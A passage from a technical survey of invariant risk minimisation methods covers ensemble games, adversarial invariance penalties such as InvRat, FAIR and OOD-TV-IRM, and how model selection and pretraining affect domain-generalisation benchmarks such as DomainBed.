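The result also depended on a favourable environment. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The ERM coefficients match data in which the effect is the label plus noise of variance 1. If so, least squares in the low-noise environment alone would give coefficients of about 0.96 on the cause and 0.04 on the effect. The bounded game converged to nearly the same coefficients because the low-noise environment had the smaller coefficient on the effect.

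The river example has no such environment. For any weight on the gauge, both regions have the same best weight on rainfall, so the only conflict is over the gauge's weight. The game keeps the smaller of the gauge's two coefficients and returns the first region's least-squares solution of 0.09 for rainfall and 0.91 for the gauge. This is hardly better than ERM's 0.06 and 0.94. The result is consistent with the theorems, because rainfall and the gauge reading are correlated, but it shows how much the third condition matters.

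Ahuja and colleagues also ran regressions with five causes and five spurious features, limiting each weight to between −2 and 2. The table shows the squared error in the coefficients with 1,000 samples. Setting every coefficient to zero would give an error of 5.

| What differs between environments | Hidden variable | ERM | IRM | Invariant causal prediction | Bounded game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
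| Noise in the label | No | 4.51 | 3.04 | 5.00 | 0.03 |
| Noise in the label | Yes | 4.35 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| Noise in the spurious features | No | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Noise in the spurious features | Yes | 1.19 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

The bounded game was far ahead when the label noise varied and one environment was again almost noiseless. Its lead over IRM was smaller when the noise in the spurious features varied, and invariant causal prediction was nearly perfect in one of those cases.

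With 20 samples, the bounded game was the worst method in all four settings, with errors from 6.1 to 9.3. Too little training may be part of the reason, since each run made 200 passes through the data in batches of 128, which allowed very few updates on small datasets. When the spurious features' noise varied, the errors were similar at 20 and 100 samples, both of which fit in one batch. At 250 samples, the game's errors were almost the same as ERM's. This would make sense if the ensemble first approaches the ERM solution and improves only once the weights reach their limits, so the bounded game should not be judged before then.

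### Damping the oscillations in federated training

Frequent oscillations are particularly inconvenient in federated learning because the parties, called clients, exchange models over a network, and each extra round of training takes time and bandwidth. *FL Games* gives the example of hospitals that hold mammograms from different machines and patient populations. Each hospital is a player in the ensemble game, and a central server coordinates the training.

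The method makes three changes to the original algorithm:

- **Memory.** Each client keeps a buffer of its most recent models, five in the experiments. When another client updates its classifier, it responds to the average of these past models as well as to the current one. A sudden change by one client therefore has less effect on the others.
- **Simultaneous turns.** All the clients update at once instead of waiting for each other.
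- **Full gradients for the representation.** When the game also learns Φ, each update of Φ uses all the data instead of one batch.

On Colored MNIST, the buffer reduced the frequency of oscillations from every step to about once every 50 rounds. On two other datasets, they occurred about once every 40 rounds. The longer interval gives more time to choose a stopping point, but training still used the accuracy threshold from 2020.

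Simultaneous turns mainly saved time. In tests with 2 to 10 clients, the number of rounds rose sharply with the number of clients when they took turns, but not when they moved together. Accuracy was similar or better with simultaneous turns. The later version of *FL Games* found that the buffer also reduced the number of rounds needed to reach "equilibrium". Since the runs end by the threshold rule, the term probably refers to the stopping point, not a proven Nash equilibrium.

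The table shows test accuracy for games with a fixed representation, averaged over five runs. Spurious CIFAR10 contains photographs of vehicles and animals, each with a black patch whose position is the spurious feature.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | Spurious CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| Game, in turns | 66.6% | 68.4% | 47.4% |
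| Game, in turns, with buffer | 66.8% | 71.8% | 45.5% |
| Game, simultaneous | 67.1% | 69.7% | 52.1% |
| Game, simultaneous, with buffer | 67.2% | 71.4% | 49.6% |

The buffer made little difference on Colored MNIST and added two or three points on Colored Fashion MNIST. On Spurious CIFAR10, every version of the game did about as well as guessing between the two classes.

The buffer's benefit is clearer when training and test accuracy are compared. Without the buffer, the turn-based game's ensemble had a training accuracy of 55.8% on Colored MNIST. By the same calculation as before, it was right 54% of the time when colour agreed with the label and 68% when it did not, so it was predicting against colour. With the buffer, these two accuracies were 62% and 67%. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the gap between them narrowed from 9 points to 5. The buffered ensembles therefore depended less on colour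 in either direction, which the test accuracy on Colored MNIST does not show.

*FL Games* also reports that test accuracy fell as each client took more local steps before sharing its model. When each client used the gradient over all its data, training accuracy settled smoothly, but the resulting predictor had lower test accuracy. Both results fit the linear analysis, in which exact best responses keep using the spurious feature and small, accurate gradient steps lead towards ERM.

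### What remains unproved for neural networks

No theorem guarantees that the game converges to an invariant predictor when the players are neural networks. *FL Games* describes the ensemble game as guaranteed to converge and generalise well, but it cites the result from "Linear Regression Games", which covers only bounded linear regression under the conditions above. *FL Games* leaves the theory of the buffered game to future work.

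The buffer also changes the game. According to the formula in *FL Games*, each client responds to the others' current models plus the average of their past ones, so once the models stop changing, each client counts every opponent twice. In the one-feature example with best coefficients 1 and 2, the weights 1 and 0 would then stay fixed, because 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. But the ensemble value is 1, so in the original game the second environment could lower its risk by raising its weight. A buffered game can therefore stop changing without reaching an equilibrium of the original game.

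Bounding a neural network's weights would not extend the guarantee for linear models to the network. The proof treats each coefficient separately, which is impossible when weights interact. If the game also learns the representation Φ, training can enlarge the features and so weaken any limit on the classifiers. Ahuja and colleagues suggest kernel regression, which is linear in a transformed set of features, as a more manageable next step, but do not prove a result for it.

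BLOC-IRM, from Zhang and colleagues, prevents the drift by making all the environments share one classifier, but it brings back a penalty.

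## Training against an adversary that knows the environment

If a representation is invariant, also knowing which environment an example came from does not improve predictions of its label. One way to test this is to train two classifiers, one on the representation alone and one that also receives the environment label. If the second predicts better, the features relate to the label differently in different environments. Several methods build this test into training by treating the second classifier as an adversary and training the representation to remove its advantage.

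This adversary predicts the label, whereas the one in domain-adversarial training predicts the environment. It is also not used to make the final predictions, unlike the per-environment classifiers in Ahuja and colleagues' ensemble game.

### The gap as a penalty

When the environments are separate datasets, an environment-aware predictor amounts to one classifier w_e for each environment. Its advantage over a single shared classifier w is

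gap(Φ) = min over w of Σ R^e(w∘Φ) − Σ min over w_e of R^e(w_e∘Φ)

with both sums over the training environments. The gap is never negative, because each separate classifier could simply copy w. It is zero when one classifier is optimal in every environment, which is the IRM constraint.

Adding λ times the gap to the total risk gives a minimax problem:

min over Φ and w, max over w_1, …, w_m: Σ [ R^e(w∘Φ) + λ × ( R^e(w∘Φ) − R^e(w_e∘Φ) ) ]

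The separate classifiers' risks appear only with a minus sign, so maximising over these classifiers minimises their risks. For any Φ, the inner maximum therefore subtracts the lowest risk that separate classifiers can reach. The shared classifier's risk appears only with a plus sign, so the best shared classifier is the one that minimises risk on the pooled data. The objective then reduces to the total risk plus λ × gap(Φ).

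With the squared loss, the gap is the average squared distance between the shared prediction and each environment's average label. With cross-entropy, it is the information the environment provides about the label once the features are known. If the classifiers are flexible enough, the gap also detects the misleading predictor in Kamath and colleagues' two-bit counterexample. IRMv1 misses this predictor because it tests only a single rescaling.

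### How weak the signal can be

In the river example, the gap is easy to calculate. The table gives the squared error summed over the two regions:

| Variables kept | One shared classifier | Separate classifiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Gauge | 1.9355 | 1.9280 | 0.0075 |
| Both | 1.8750 | 1.8615 | 0.0135 |

Knowing the region improves the gauge's predictions by only 0.4%. Switching from the gauge to rainfall removes this gap but adds about 28.06 to the error, so the penalty weight has to exceed 28.06/0.00749, or about 3,745. A smaller weight can be worse than none, because between about 10 and 3,745 the gauge alone minimises the objective. In that range, dropping rainfall lowers the objective because it nearly halves the gap and barely reduces accuracy.

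Even λ = 3,745 is enough only if the method must either keep or drop each variable entirely. If Φ can return a weighted sum of rainfall and the gauge, adding a small multiple of the gauge to rainfall lowers the error in proportion to that multiple, but the gap grows only with the fourth power of the multiple. At λ = 10,000, the best such predictor still gives rainfall a coefficient of about 0.76 and the gauge 0.44. At λ = 1,000,000, the gauge's coefficient is about 0.09.

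The signal is weak because the gauge works almost equally well in both regions. In the version from Arjovsky's thesis, where the gauge's scale doubles between environments, a weight of about 5 is enough to make rainfall the best choice of variables. More varied environments therefore help far more than a better adversary could.

### What can go wrong in training

The gap assumes that every classifier has reached its optimum. In practice, training approximates the inner maximum with a few gradient steps on a limited sample, which causes three problems.

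An undertrained adversary makes a representation look more invariant than it is. For the gauge, the best separate coefficients are 0.952 and 0.976, and the best shared one is 0.968. If each separate coefficient is off by 0.011, the measured gap disappears. With larger errors the gap becomes negative, and an objective that simply adds λ times the gap then favours representations that the adversary fits poorly.

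An overfitted adversary instead finds differences that are only sampling noise. Suppose each region has n days of records, and training scores the classifiers on the same days it fitted them to. Rainfall's true gap is zero, but its measured gap averages about 13.3/n, because the river level is noisy and the fitted coefficients differ by chance. The gauge's measured gap averages about 0.0075 + 1/n. With 1,000 days per region, the averages are 0.0133 for rainfall and 0.0085 for the gauge, so rainfall, the cause, looks less invariant than the gauge, the spurious feature. Rainfall has the smaller average gap only above about 1,650 days. Scoring the classifiers on fresh data would remove this upward bias.

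The third problem is that alternating steps can cycle. If one player chooses x to minimise x × y and the other chooses y to maximise it, the solution is x = y = 0, but alternating gradient steps circle that point without reaching it. Modified gradient methods solve this example. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) cites many papers proving that gradient methods can find the global optimum when the objective is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's, but neural networks do not generally meet that condition.

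### Invariant Rationalization: selecting words

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used an environment-aware adversary to explain text classifiers. Rationalisation methods select a short passage, the *rationale*, and predict the label from it alone. They usually choose the passage that predicts the label best, even though it may be only spuriously correlated with the label. In beer reviews, for example, a beer that smells good usually tastes good too, so a sentence about taste can predict the smell rating.

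Their method, InvRat, has three players. A generator selects the rationale Z from the text, an environment-agnostic predictor sees only Z, and an environment-aware predictor sees Z and the environment. If L_i and L_e are the cross-entropy losses of the agnostic and aware predictors, the objective is

min over the generator and the agnostic predictor, max over the aware predictor: L_i + λ × h(L_i − L_e)

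The function h is increasing and convex. It can be the identity or a function that returns zero for negative inputs. The second choice partly addresses the problem of an undertrained adversary, because making the aware predictor worse than the agnostic one then does not reduce the generator's loss. The players take alternating gradient steps.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the principle with three binary variables: a cause of the label, an effect of the label, and a variable that depends on both. Each predicts the label with 90% accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the cause. Changing how often the cause occurs is enough to distinguish it from the other two. If the cause equals 1 in 60% of cases in a second environment instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, it still predicts the label with 90% accuracy whichever value it takes. But the effect's accuracy becomes 92.6% when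 it equals 1 and 86.7% when it equals 0, and the third variable's becomes 91.2% and 88.3%.

They also prove that selecting the cause minimises the worst-case test loss if the test environment may change everything except the label's dependence on the cause. As in Toyota and Fukumizu's proof, the key step is that the test environment can turn the other variables into unrelated noise. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* proves a related result for any invariant set of variables. Under a technical condition on the inputs, the best predictor from that set has the lowest worst-case risk over environments that preserve the label's distribution given the set. But each invariant set has its own family of environments, so the result cannot be used to choose between two such sets.

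Chang and colleagues assume enough data, sufficiently flexible predictors and convergence to the global optimum, so neither theorem covers the training procedure, including whether it overfits or cycles.

The first experiment used 25,000 film reviews for training, with a comma or full stop added to the start of each sentence. The punctuation matched the review's label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% in the test data. RNP, a standard method that selects the most predictive passage, highlighted the added punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews and reached 72.3% accuracy. InvRat never highlighted it and reached 87.1%. Punctuation was uninformative in the validation data, which helped in choosing the settings for both methods.

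The second experiment used beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. The table shows how well 20-word rationales matched these marks, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that were marked and the share of marked words that were selected. 3Player is a version of RNP with an opponent trained to predict the label from the unselected words.

| Aspect | RNP | 3Player | InvRat |
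|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

The three methods' validation accuracies were within five points of each other on every aspect, so accuracy was a weak indicator of whether a method had found the right sentences. InvRat also had the best F1 scores for 10-word and 30-word rationales, except for aroma at 10 words, where 3Player was ahead by 0.2. People who saw only the rationale were best at guessing which aspect it concerned when it came from InvRat.

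Chang and colleagues created the two environments in this experiment by training a linear model to predict the target rating from the ratings of other aspects, then splitting the reviews by the size of its error. That error depends on the target rating, so even the correct sentences may relate to the label differently in the two environments, which would violate the invariance assumption. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues warn against using side information that is an effect of the label. The results suggest that any violation was mild here.

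### FAIR: selecting variables with statistical guarantees

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, developed a method called FAIR, short for focused adversarial invariance regularisation. It assumes that the inputs are meaningful variables and that, for some unknown subset of them, the average label is the same function in every environment. The method looks for both the subset and the function:

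min over g, max over all f_e: Σ E[ ℓ(Y, g(X)) ] + γ × Σ E[ (Y − g(X)) × f_e(X) − f_e(X)²/2 ]

Here g is the predictor, γ is the penalty weight, and f_e is a *test function* that the adversary uses to find a pattern in the predictor's errors in environment e. If the average error at some input is r, the expression in the second sum becomes r × f − f²/2, which reaches its maximum of r²/2 at f = r. An ideal adversary therefore sets f_e to the average error at each input, and the penalty is half the average of that error squared. With the squared loss and the best shared predictor for a given set of variables, the penalty is half the gap in the river table.

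The test functions are "focused", meaning that they may use only the variables that g uses. Without this restriction, the method would fail. In the river example, the adversary could use the gauge to predict the errors of the rainfall rule, and would penalise the correct predictor for not using the gauge. The penalty would then pull g towards ordinary regression on all the variables.

#### How FAIR searches

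To avoid trying every subset separately, FAIR gives each variable a gate that is open with some probability, and training adjusts the probabilities. An open-or-shut gate has no useful gradient, so FAIR replaces it with a smooth approximation, known as the Gumbel approximation, which becomes sharper during training. In the linear experiments, one round of training consisted of these steps:

1. Draw a random value for each gate.
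2. Take one gradient step on the predictor and the gate probabilities, to reduce the whole objective.
3. Take three gradient steps on the test functions, to increase the penalty.

FAIR uses the extra steps in each round to guard against an undertrained adversary. In the theory for neural networks, the test functions also have two more layers than the predictor and twice its width, so that they can represent any remaining error.

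The term −f²/2 reduces cycling. Suppose a prediction is too high by 1, and the predictor and a test function take alternating steps of size 0.5 on the penalty alone. By the seventh round, the error is −1.02 without the squared term, so it has changed sign but not shrunk. With the squared term, it is −0.11. Gu and colleagues point out that, in linear models, the term also makes the penalty depend on the input variances in the same way as the ordinary risk does, once the adversary has responded. An earlier method, EILLS, effectively squared those variances and was less stable.

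This still does not make the search easy. Gu and colleagues describe the training dynamics as "highly non-stable" and found that the trained coefficients approached their true values more slowly than ordinary least squares estimates would. They therefore keep only the variables whose gates are more than 90% open and fit an ordinary regression on them. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) observes that existing general methods rely on explicit or implicit exhaustive search, and asks whether the problem is fundamentally hard. Gu and colleagues state that even in the linear case no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find the answer from invariance alone.

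#### What the guarantees cover

FAIR's main theorem relies on an *identification condition*. If adding a set of variables S to the correct ones would bias pooled least squares, the average label given S must differ between at least two environments. Under this condition and some standard regularity conditions, FAIR can recover the invariant function from two environments. With enough data, it keeps every correct variable and discards every variable that would bias the result, though it may also keep harmless extra variables.

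IRM needs more environments than FAIR partly because it can mix variables. In the earlier example, the sum of greenness and brightness looked invariant, although neither variable was. If FAIR uses both variables, it has to test both, and the best classifier for each country would weight them differently (4 and 2 in one, 2 and 4 in the other). Gu and colleagues note that FAIR loses this advantage if it learns a linear representation. It would then need at least as many environments as the representation has dimensions, even if someone specified that number in advance.

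The theorem also states how large the penalty weight must be:

γ ≥ 8 × max over S of b(S)/d(S)

Here b(S) is the squared bias from adding S to the correct variables, and d(S) measures how much the best prediction from S varies between environments. For the gauge in the river example, b is 14.06 and d is 0.0037, so a weight γ of about 30,000 would be sufficient, or about 7,500 if the data were unlimited. But Gu and colleagues recommend a weight such as 36 for finding causes, and at 36 FAIR would keep the gauge and drop rainfall. With large samples the weight hardly matters, as they argue, but only once it exceeds a threshold that nobody can calculate without already knowing the correct variables.

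FAIR's theory is strongest on sampling noise. With enough data, FAIR's error shrinks at the same rate as if the correct variables were known from the start, up to logarithmic factors. Neither the complexity of the spurious relations nor the penalty weight affects this rate. For example, if the hardest part of the invariant function combines three variables and has bounded second derivatives, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/7), where n is the sample size. Another part of the bound covers smaller samples, where FAIR may still select the wrong variables. But these results describe a solution of the minimax problem and do not show that the gradient procedure finds one.

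If the label's mechanism never changes and no hidden variable interferes, the set of variables that FAIR is designed to find contains the direct causes of the label. It also contains any effects of the label that no training environment has disturbed, either directly or through another effect, and the other causes of those effects. The set shrinks towards the direct causes as the environments disturb more of the effects. Gu and colleagues call its members "pragmatic direct causes", because their relation to the label still holds in new environments that disturb only the variables already disturbed in training.

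Prior knowledge can sometimes replace data from multiple environments. If the invariant relation is known to be linear, pairing a linear predictor with neural-network test functions makes it possible to reject a spurious set of variables because its relation to the label is nonlinear, even when all the data come from one environment.

#### Experiments with FAIR

In a simulation with 70 variables and two environments, the label had at least five causes and five effects, and only its dependence on its causes stayed the same between environments. Pooled least squares had a squared coefficient error of about 1.5 however much data it received. FAIR's error was about 0.01 with 1,000 examples per environment. With 5,000 examples per environment and the final regression, its error was close to that of a regression on the true causes. In a smaller simulation with 15 variables, only FAIR and EILLS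 had errors that kept shrinking towards zero with more data. The methods that failed included IRM and invariant causal prediction.

A more realistic test used a light tunnel, a physical device whose causal structure is known. The task was to predict the reading of an infrared sensor behind two polarising filters. The causes were the intensities of three colours of light and the angles of the two filters, and another sensor's reading was a spurious feature. With 1,000 examples from each of two environments, FAIR with neural networks recovered the five causes. The linear version missed the angles, because the light that passes depends on the squared cosine of the difference between them. A non-linear form of invariant causal prediction selected no variables.

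After the final regression, FAIR explained about 91% of the variance no matter how the experimenters disturbed the other sensors. A neural network using all the variables explained more while the spurious sensor was undisturbed, but its figure fell by about 20 percentage points when they altered that sensor strongly. The final regression is risky with little data. In runs with 200 examples where FAIR had chosen the wrong variables, the adversarially trained predictor did clearly better than a new regression on those variables.

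Gu and colleagues also applied FAIR to pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, using 500 features from a pretrained image network as the variables. Backgrounds matched the birds in 90–95% of pictures in one environment, 70–75% in the other and 2% in the test data. FAIR performed almost as well as a linear model trained on data where backgrounds were uninformative. IRM and GroupDRO did worse than an ordinary linear model trained only on the second environment. This shows that FAIR can work with images if suitable features already exist, although here it had 50,000 pictures from each environment.

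### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

Another adversary controls the penalty weight instead of a classifier. It comes from a reinterpretation of IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024). The *total variation* of a function is how much it rises and falls in total, calculated as the integral of the size of its gradient. Engineers use it to remove noise from images, because noise adds many small rises and falls.

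Lai and Wang treat the classifier in IRMv1's penalty as a function of the environment, w(e), so that the sum of squared gradients over environments becomes an integral over classifiers:

∫ |∇_w R(w∘Φ)|² dν

The measure ν sets the weight of each classifier. In this reading, IRMv1 smooths the risk as a denoising method smooths an image, with the environment as the noise.

The reading needs several conditions, including a strong one that Φ is uncorrelated with the environment and that the environment affects the risk only through w. Lai and Wang defend this condition by arguing that Φ is the invariant representation that training is meant to find. The condition therefore describes the result of successful training, and cannot explain how training reaches that result from a representation that still uses spurious features.

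The reinterpretation suggests a new penalty. Squaring the gradient penalises one sharp jump more than a gradual change of the same size. Going from 0 to 1 in a single step gives a squared variation of 1, but four steps of a quarter give 0.25. The unsquared variation is 1 in both cases, so penalising it can remove small fluctuations while leaving sharp edges intact. Lai and Wang therefore average the absolute gradients before squaring the result. If the gradients in two environments are 0.1 and 0.3, the new penalty is 0.04, while the average of the squares is 0.05.

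#### The opponent and its equilibrium

Lai and Wang also argue that a fixed penalty weight cannot in general turn this objective into the out-of-distribution risk, and that the weight should vary with Φ. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the weight the output of a second neural network. Their method, OOD-TV-IRM, solves

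min over Φ, max over Ψ: E[R(w∘Φ)] + λ(Ψ, Φ) × ( E|∇_w R(w∘Φ)| )²

The weight network has parameters Ψ and takes all of Φ's parameters as input, which was about 11.2 million numbers when Φ was an image network. Each round takes one step on Φ to reduce the objective, then one step on Ψ to increase it. In a version for data without environment labels, the opponent also divides the data into environments, as in *ZIN*.

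Wang and colleagues call the solution a *semi-Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice has to be the best reply to the other's fixed choice. Here only Ψ has to meet that condition, while Φ has to be the best choice given that Ψ may respond to it. Suppose that Ψ has two possible replies. The first gives representation A a loss of 1 and representation B a loss of 3, and the second gives A a loss of 4 and B a loss of 2. Ψ is chosen to maximise the loss, so A would lead to a loss of 4 and B to a loss of 3, which makes B the better choice for Φ. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because with the first reply fixed, switching from B to A would reduce the loss from 3 to 1.

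Wang and colleagues prove that every solution of their minimax problem is a semi-Nash equilibrium, which follows almost directly from the definition. They also prove that a solution exists if the functions are continuous and the parameters lie in a closed, bounded set. The bound matters because the squared gradient term is never negative and does not depend on Ψ, so the opponent can only gain by making λ larger. Without a bound, there may be no largest value. Wang and colleagues justify the bound by noting that computers can store numbers only up to a certain size.

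An exact solution could therefore use an extremely large penalty weight. In practice, training stops long before that, and the method resembles IRM with a weight that rises over time. The method also unintentionally allows Φ's loss to fall without Φ becoming more invariant. Because λ depends on Φ's parameters, training can move them to values for which the network returns a smaller weight.

#### What the convergence theorem proves

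The convergence theorem covers training in which each gradient is divided by its length and the k-th step has length 1/k^p, for some p greater than 1. These lengths have a finite sum, so both players' parameters must converge whatever the objective is. With p = 2, neither player's parameters can move more than about 1.64 from where they started, so if the nearest solution were 10 units away, training would converge without reaching it. The proof uses nothing else about the problem, and it does not show that the limit is a semi-Nash equilibrium or even a good predictor.

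The theorem therefore rules out endless cycling by requiring the steps to shrink, but it does not establish whether the opponent is undertrained. The experiments mostly relied on practical measures. On simulated data, Wang and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs before starting the adversarial phase, then used Adam, a standard optimiser that the theorem does not cover. The objective and parameters stabilised within about 400 further epochs.

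#### Experiments with a learned weight

The table shows results in the worst test environment, averaged over ten runs, for methods that received environment labels. Higher is better except for house prices, where the figure is the mean squared error.

| Data | IRM | IRM, learned weight | Unsquared variation | Unsquared variation, learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 85.6% | 88.3% | 86.2% | 88.8% |
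| CelebA (smiling faces) | 74.1% | 75.5% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Land cover | 64.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| House prices | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The learned weight helped in every row. Most accuracy gains were between one and three points, about one or two standard deviations between runs, but the improvement on house prices was much larger. The learned weight also improved the version without environment labels on all seven datasets. On NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in varied settings, accuracy on vehicles rose from 71.8% to 78.7%.

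The total-variation penalty contributed less than the learned weight. Without that weight, the penalty made little difference when environment labels were available, except on house prices. Without labels, it had worse average results than the squared penalty on six of the seven datasets. A simple schedule that raises the weight during training might therefore achieve much of the same improvement.

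The comparisons also leave out ERM. The learned weight did not always beat older methods. On CelebA without environment labels, it reached a worst-case accuracy of at most 69.0%, while EIIL reached 72.4%.

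## Choosing among trained models and judging the result

Training an invariant predictor produces many candidate models, because the penalty weight, the length of the warm-up and the random starting point all affect the result. The usual way to pick one is by its accuracy on *validation data*, examples kept out of training. These normally come from the training environments, where a spurious feature is as useful as it was during training. The model with the highest validation accuracy is therefore likely to use the spurious feature.

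### Four ways to choose between two models

In Colored MNIST, colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in training but 10% in the test, and shape is right 75% of the time throughout. Suppose the only candidates are a model that uses colour alone and one that uses shape alone:

| Data used for choosing | Score of colour model | Score of shape model | Test accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
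| Validation data from the training environments | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Each training environment in turn, held out of training | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Worst combination of label and colour in the validation data | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| The test environment | 10% | 75% | 75% |

Holding out an environment doesn't help here, because a given colour predicts the same label in both. A colour model trained where colour is 90% reliable scores 80% in the other environment, and one trained in that other environment scores 90% in the first. A third training environment would change which model is chosen only if colour agreed with the label in less than 55% of its pictures. Comparing the models by their worst accuracy in any environment, instead of their average, would raise that threshold to 75%.

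Scoring a model on its worst combination of label and colour works because the colour model gets every picture wrong when the two disagree. But someone has to record the colour of each picture, which requires knowing which feature is spurious. Choosing a model on the test environment requires labelled data from where the model will be used, and anyone with such data could also train on them.

Most successes on Colored MNIST relied on the test environment, including those of Arjovsky and colleagues; Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou; and Yoshida and Slavakis. Other studies relied on prior knowledge. Creager and colleagues used group labels on CivilComments, and the stopping rule for the ensemble game required knowing how accurate an invariant predictor should be.

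### DomainBed: the same tuning for every method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-written the original IRM paper, argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a software testbed that trains and tunes every method in the same way. The version of the paper published in 2021 compared fourteen methods on seven image datasets, using 58,000 trained models.

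Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on each environment in a dataset in turn and trained on the others. For each method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They then chose among the 20 models in three ways: by training-environment validation, by holding out each training environment in turn, and by test-environment accuracy. To limit what the test data could reveal, they scored only the final model from each combination, without early stopping. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices.

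Two of the datasets are artificial: Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose environments are digits turned by different angles. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has camera-trap pictures from four locations. In PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the environments are mostly styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. The table shows average accuracy over the test environments, in per cent:

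| Dataset | ERM, chosen on training environments | IRM, chosen on training environments | ERM, chosen on test environment | IRM, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
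| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.4 | 68.7 | 66.9 |

With training-environment validation, IRM's average accuracy was 1.2 points below ERM's, and DomainNet alone accounts for 1.0 of those points. IRM's DomainNet result was also uncertain, with a standard error of 2.8 points. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across environments, did best under this rule, averaging 67.5%, less than a point above ERM. By comparison, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points.

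Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules, and that no improvement was statistically significant. But in one case in their own results, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%), when they held out each training environment in turn.

#### What fair tuning changed on Colored MNIST

The familiar test on Colored MNIST, in which colour is misleading in 90% of the pictures, is only one of the three that DomainBed averages. These are the accuracies on that test alone:

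| How the model was chosen | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Each training environment in turn, held out | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Test environment | 28.7% | 58.5% |

IRM's advantage almost disappeared when models were chosen without test data. The 23.1% result has a standard error of 10.7 points, so it is weak evidence of any benefit. When both methods could use the test environment, IRM led by 30 points. It had led by 50 points in the 2019 experiment, where only IRM had been tuned.

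The range of penalty weights helps explain the 10.2%. DomainBed tried weights from 0.1 to 100,000, and at the low end IRM is nearly the same as ERM. Validation on the training environments favours these weak penalties because they let the model use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods they tested can behave like ERM in this way, which makes their similar averages less surprising.

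When the reversed environment was part of the training data, ERM scored 50% in the test if models were chosen by holding out training environments, compared with 72% to 73% under ordinary validation. This is probably because a model trained on one environment learned a colour rule that was wrong in the other, and so scored only 10% to 20% there. A model that had learned nothing scored 50%, so selecting on held-out accuracy would have favoured settings that prevented learning.

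### Test information in the pretrained network

A comparison can be biased even if nobody looks at the test labels. The networks in DomainBed's photographic experiments had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some of which resemble the test pictures. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured the effect by training only the last layer of such a network. This gave 67.9% accuracy on OfficeHome, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network, so the score depended mainly on what the network had learned beforehand.

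The result changed when Yu and colleagues used a network pretrained on images without labels. Training only its last layer gave 43.4%, and training all of it gave 57.3%. They therefore recommend pretraining without labels or starting from random weights. This makes the comparison between methods cleaner but gives lower scores than a practitioner would get from the best available network.

They also recommend testing each model in several environments. When settings were chosen separately for each test environment, using test data to choose them raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the dataset and the environments. This advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to serve three test environments. The choice of validation data evidently has a much larger effect when the spurious relation reverses, as in Colored MNIST, where choosing on the test environment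 raised IRM's accuracy by 48 points.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared IRM and ERM on artificial image tests while developing a method of their own. Their method, eX2L, trains a second classifier to recognise the spurious feature and penalises the main classifier for looking at the same parts of the picture. One of the tests was Spawrious, which consists of computer-generated pictures of dogs whose breeds appear with different backgrounds in training and testing. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs:

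| Dataset | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 ± 2.9 | 65.1 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 ± 15.8 | 89.2 ± 2.4 | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 84.4 ± 3.0 |
| Spawrious, easy version | 91.0 ± 1.1 | 93.0 ± 1.3 | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 86.2 ± 3.1 |
| Spawrious, hard version | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |

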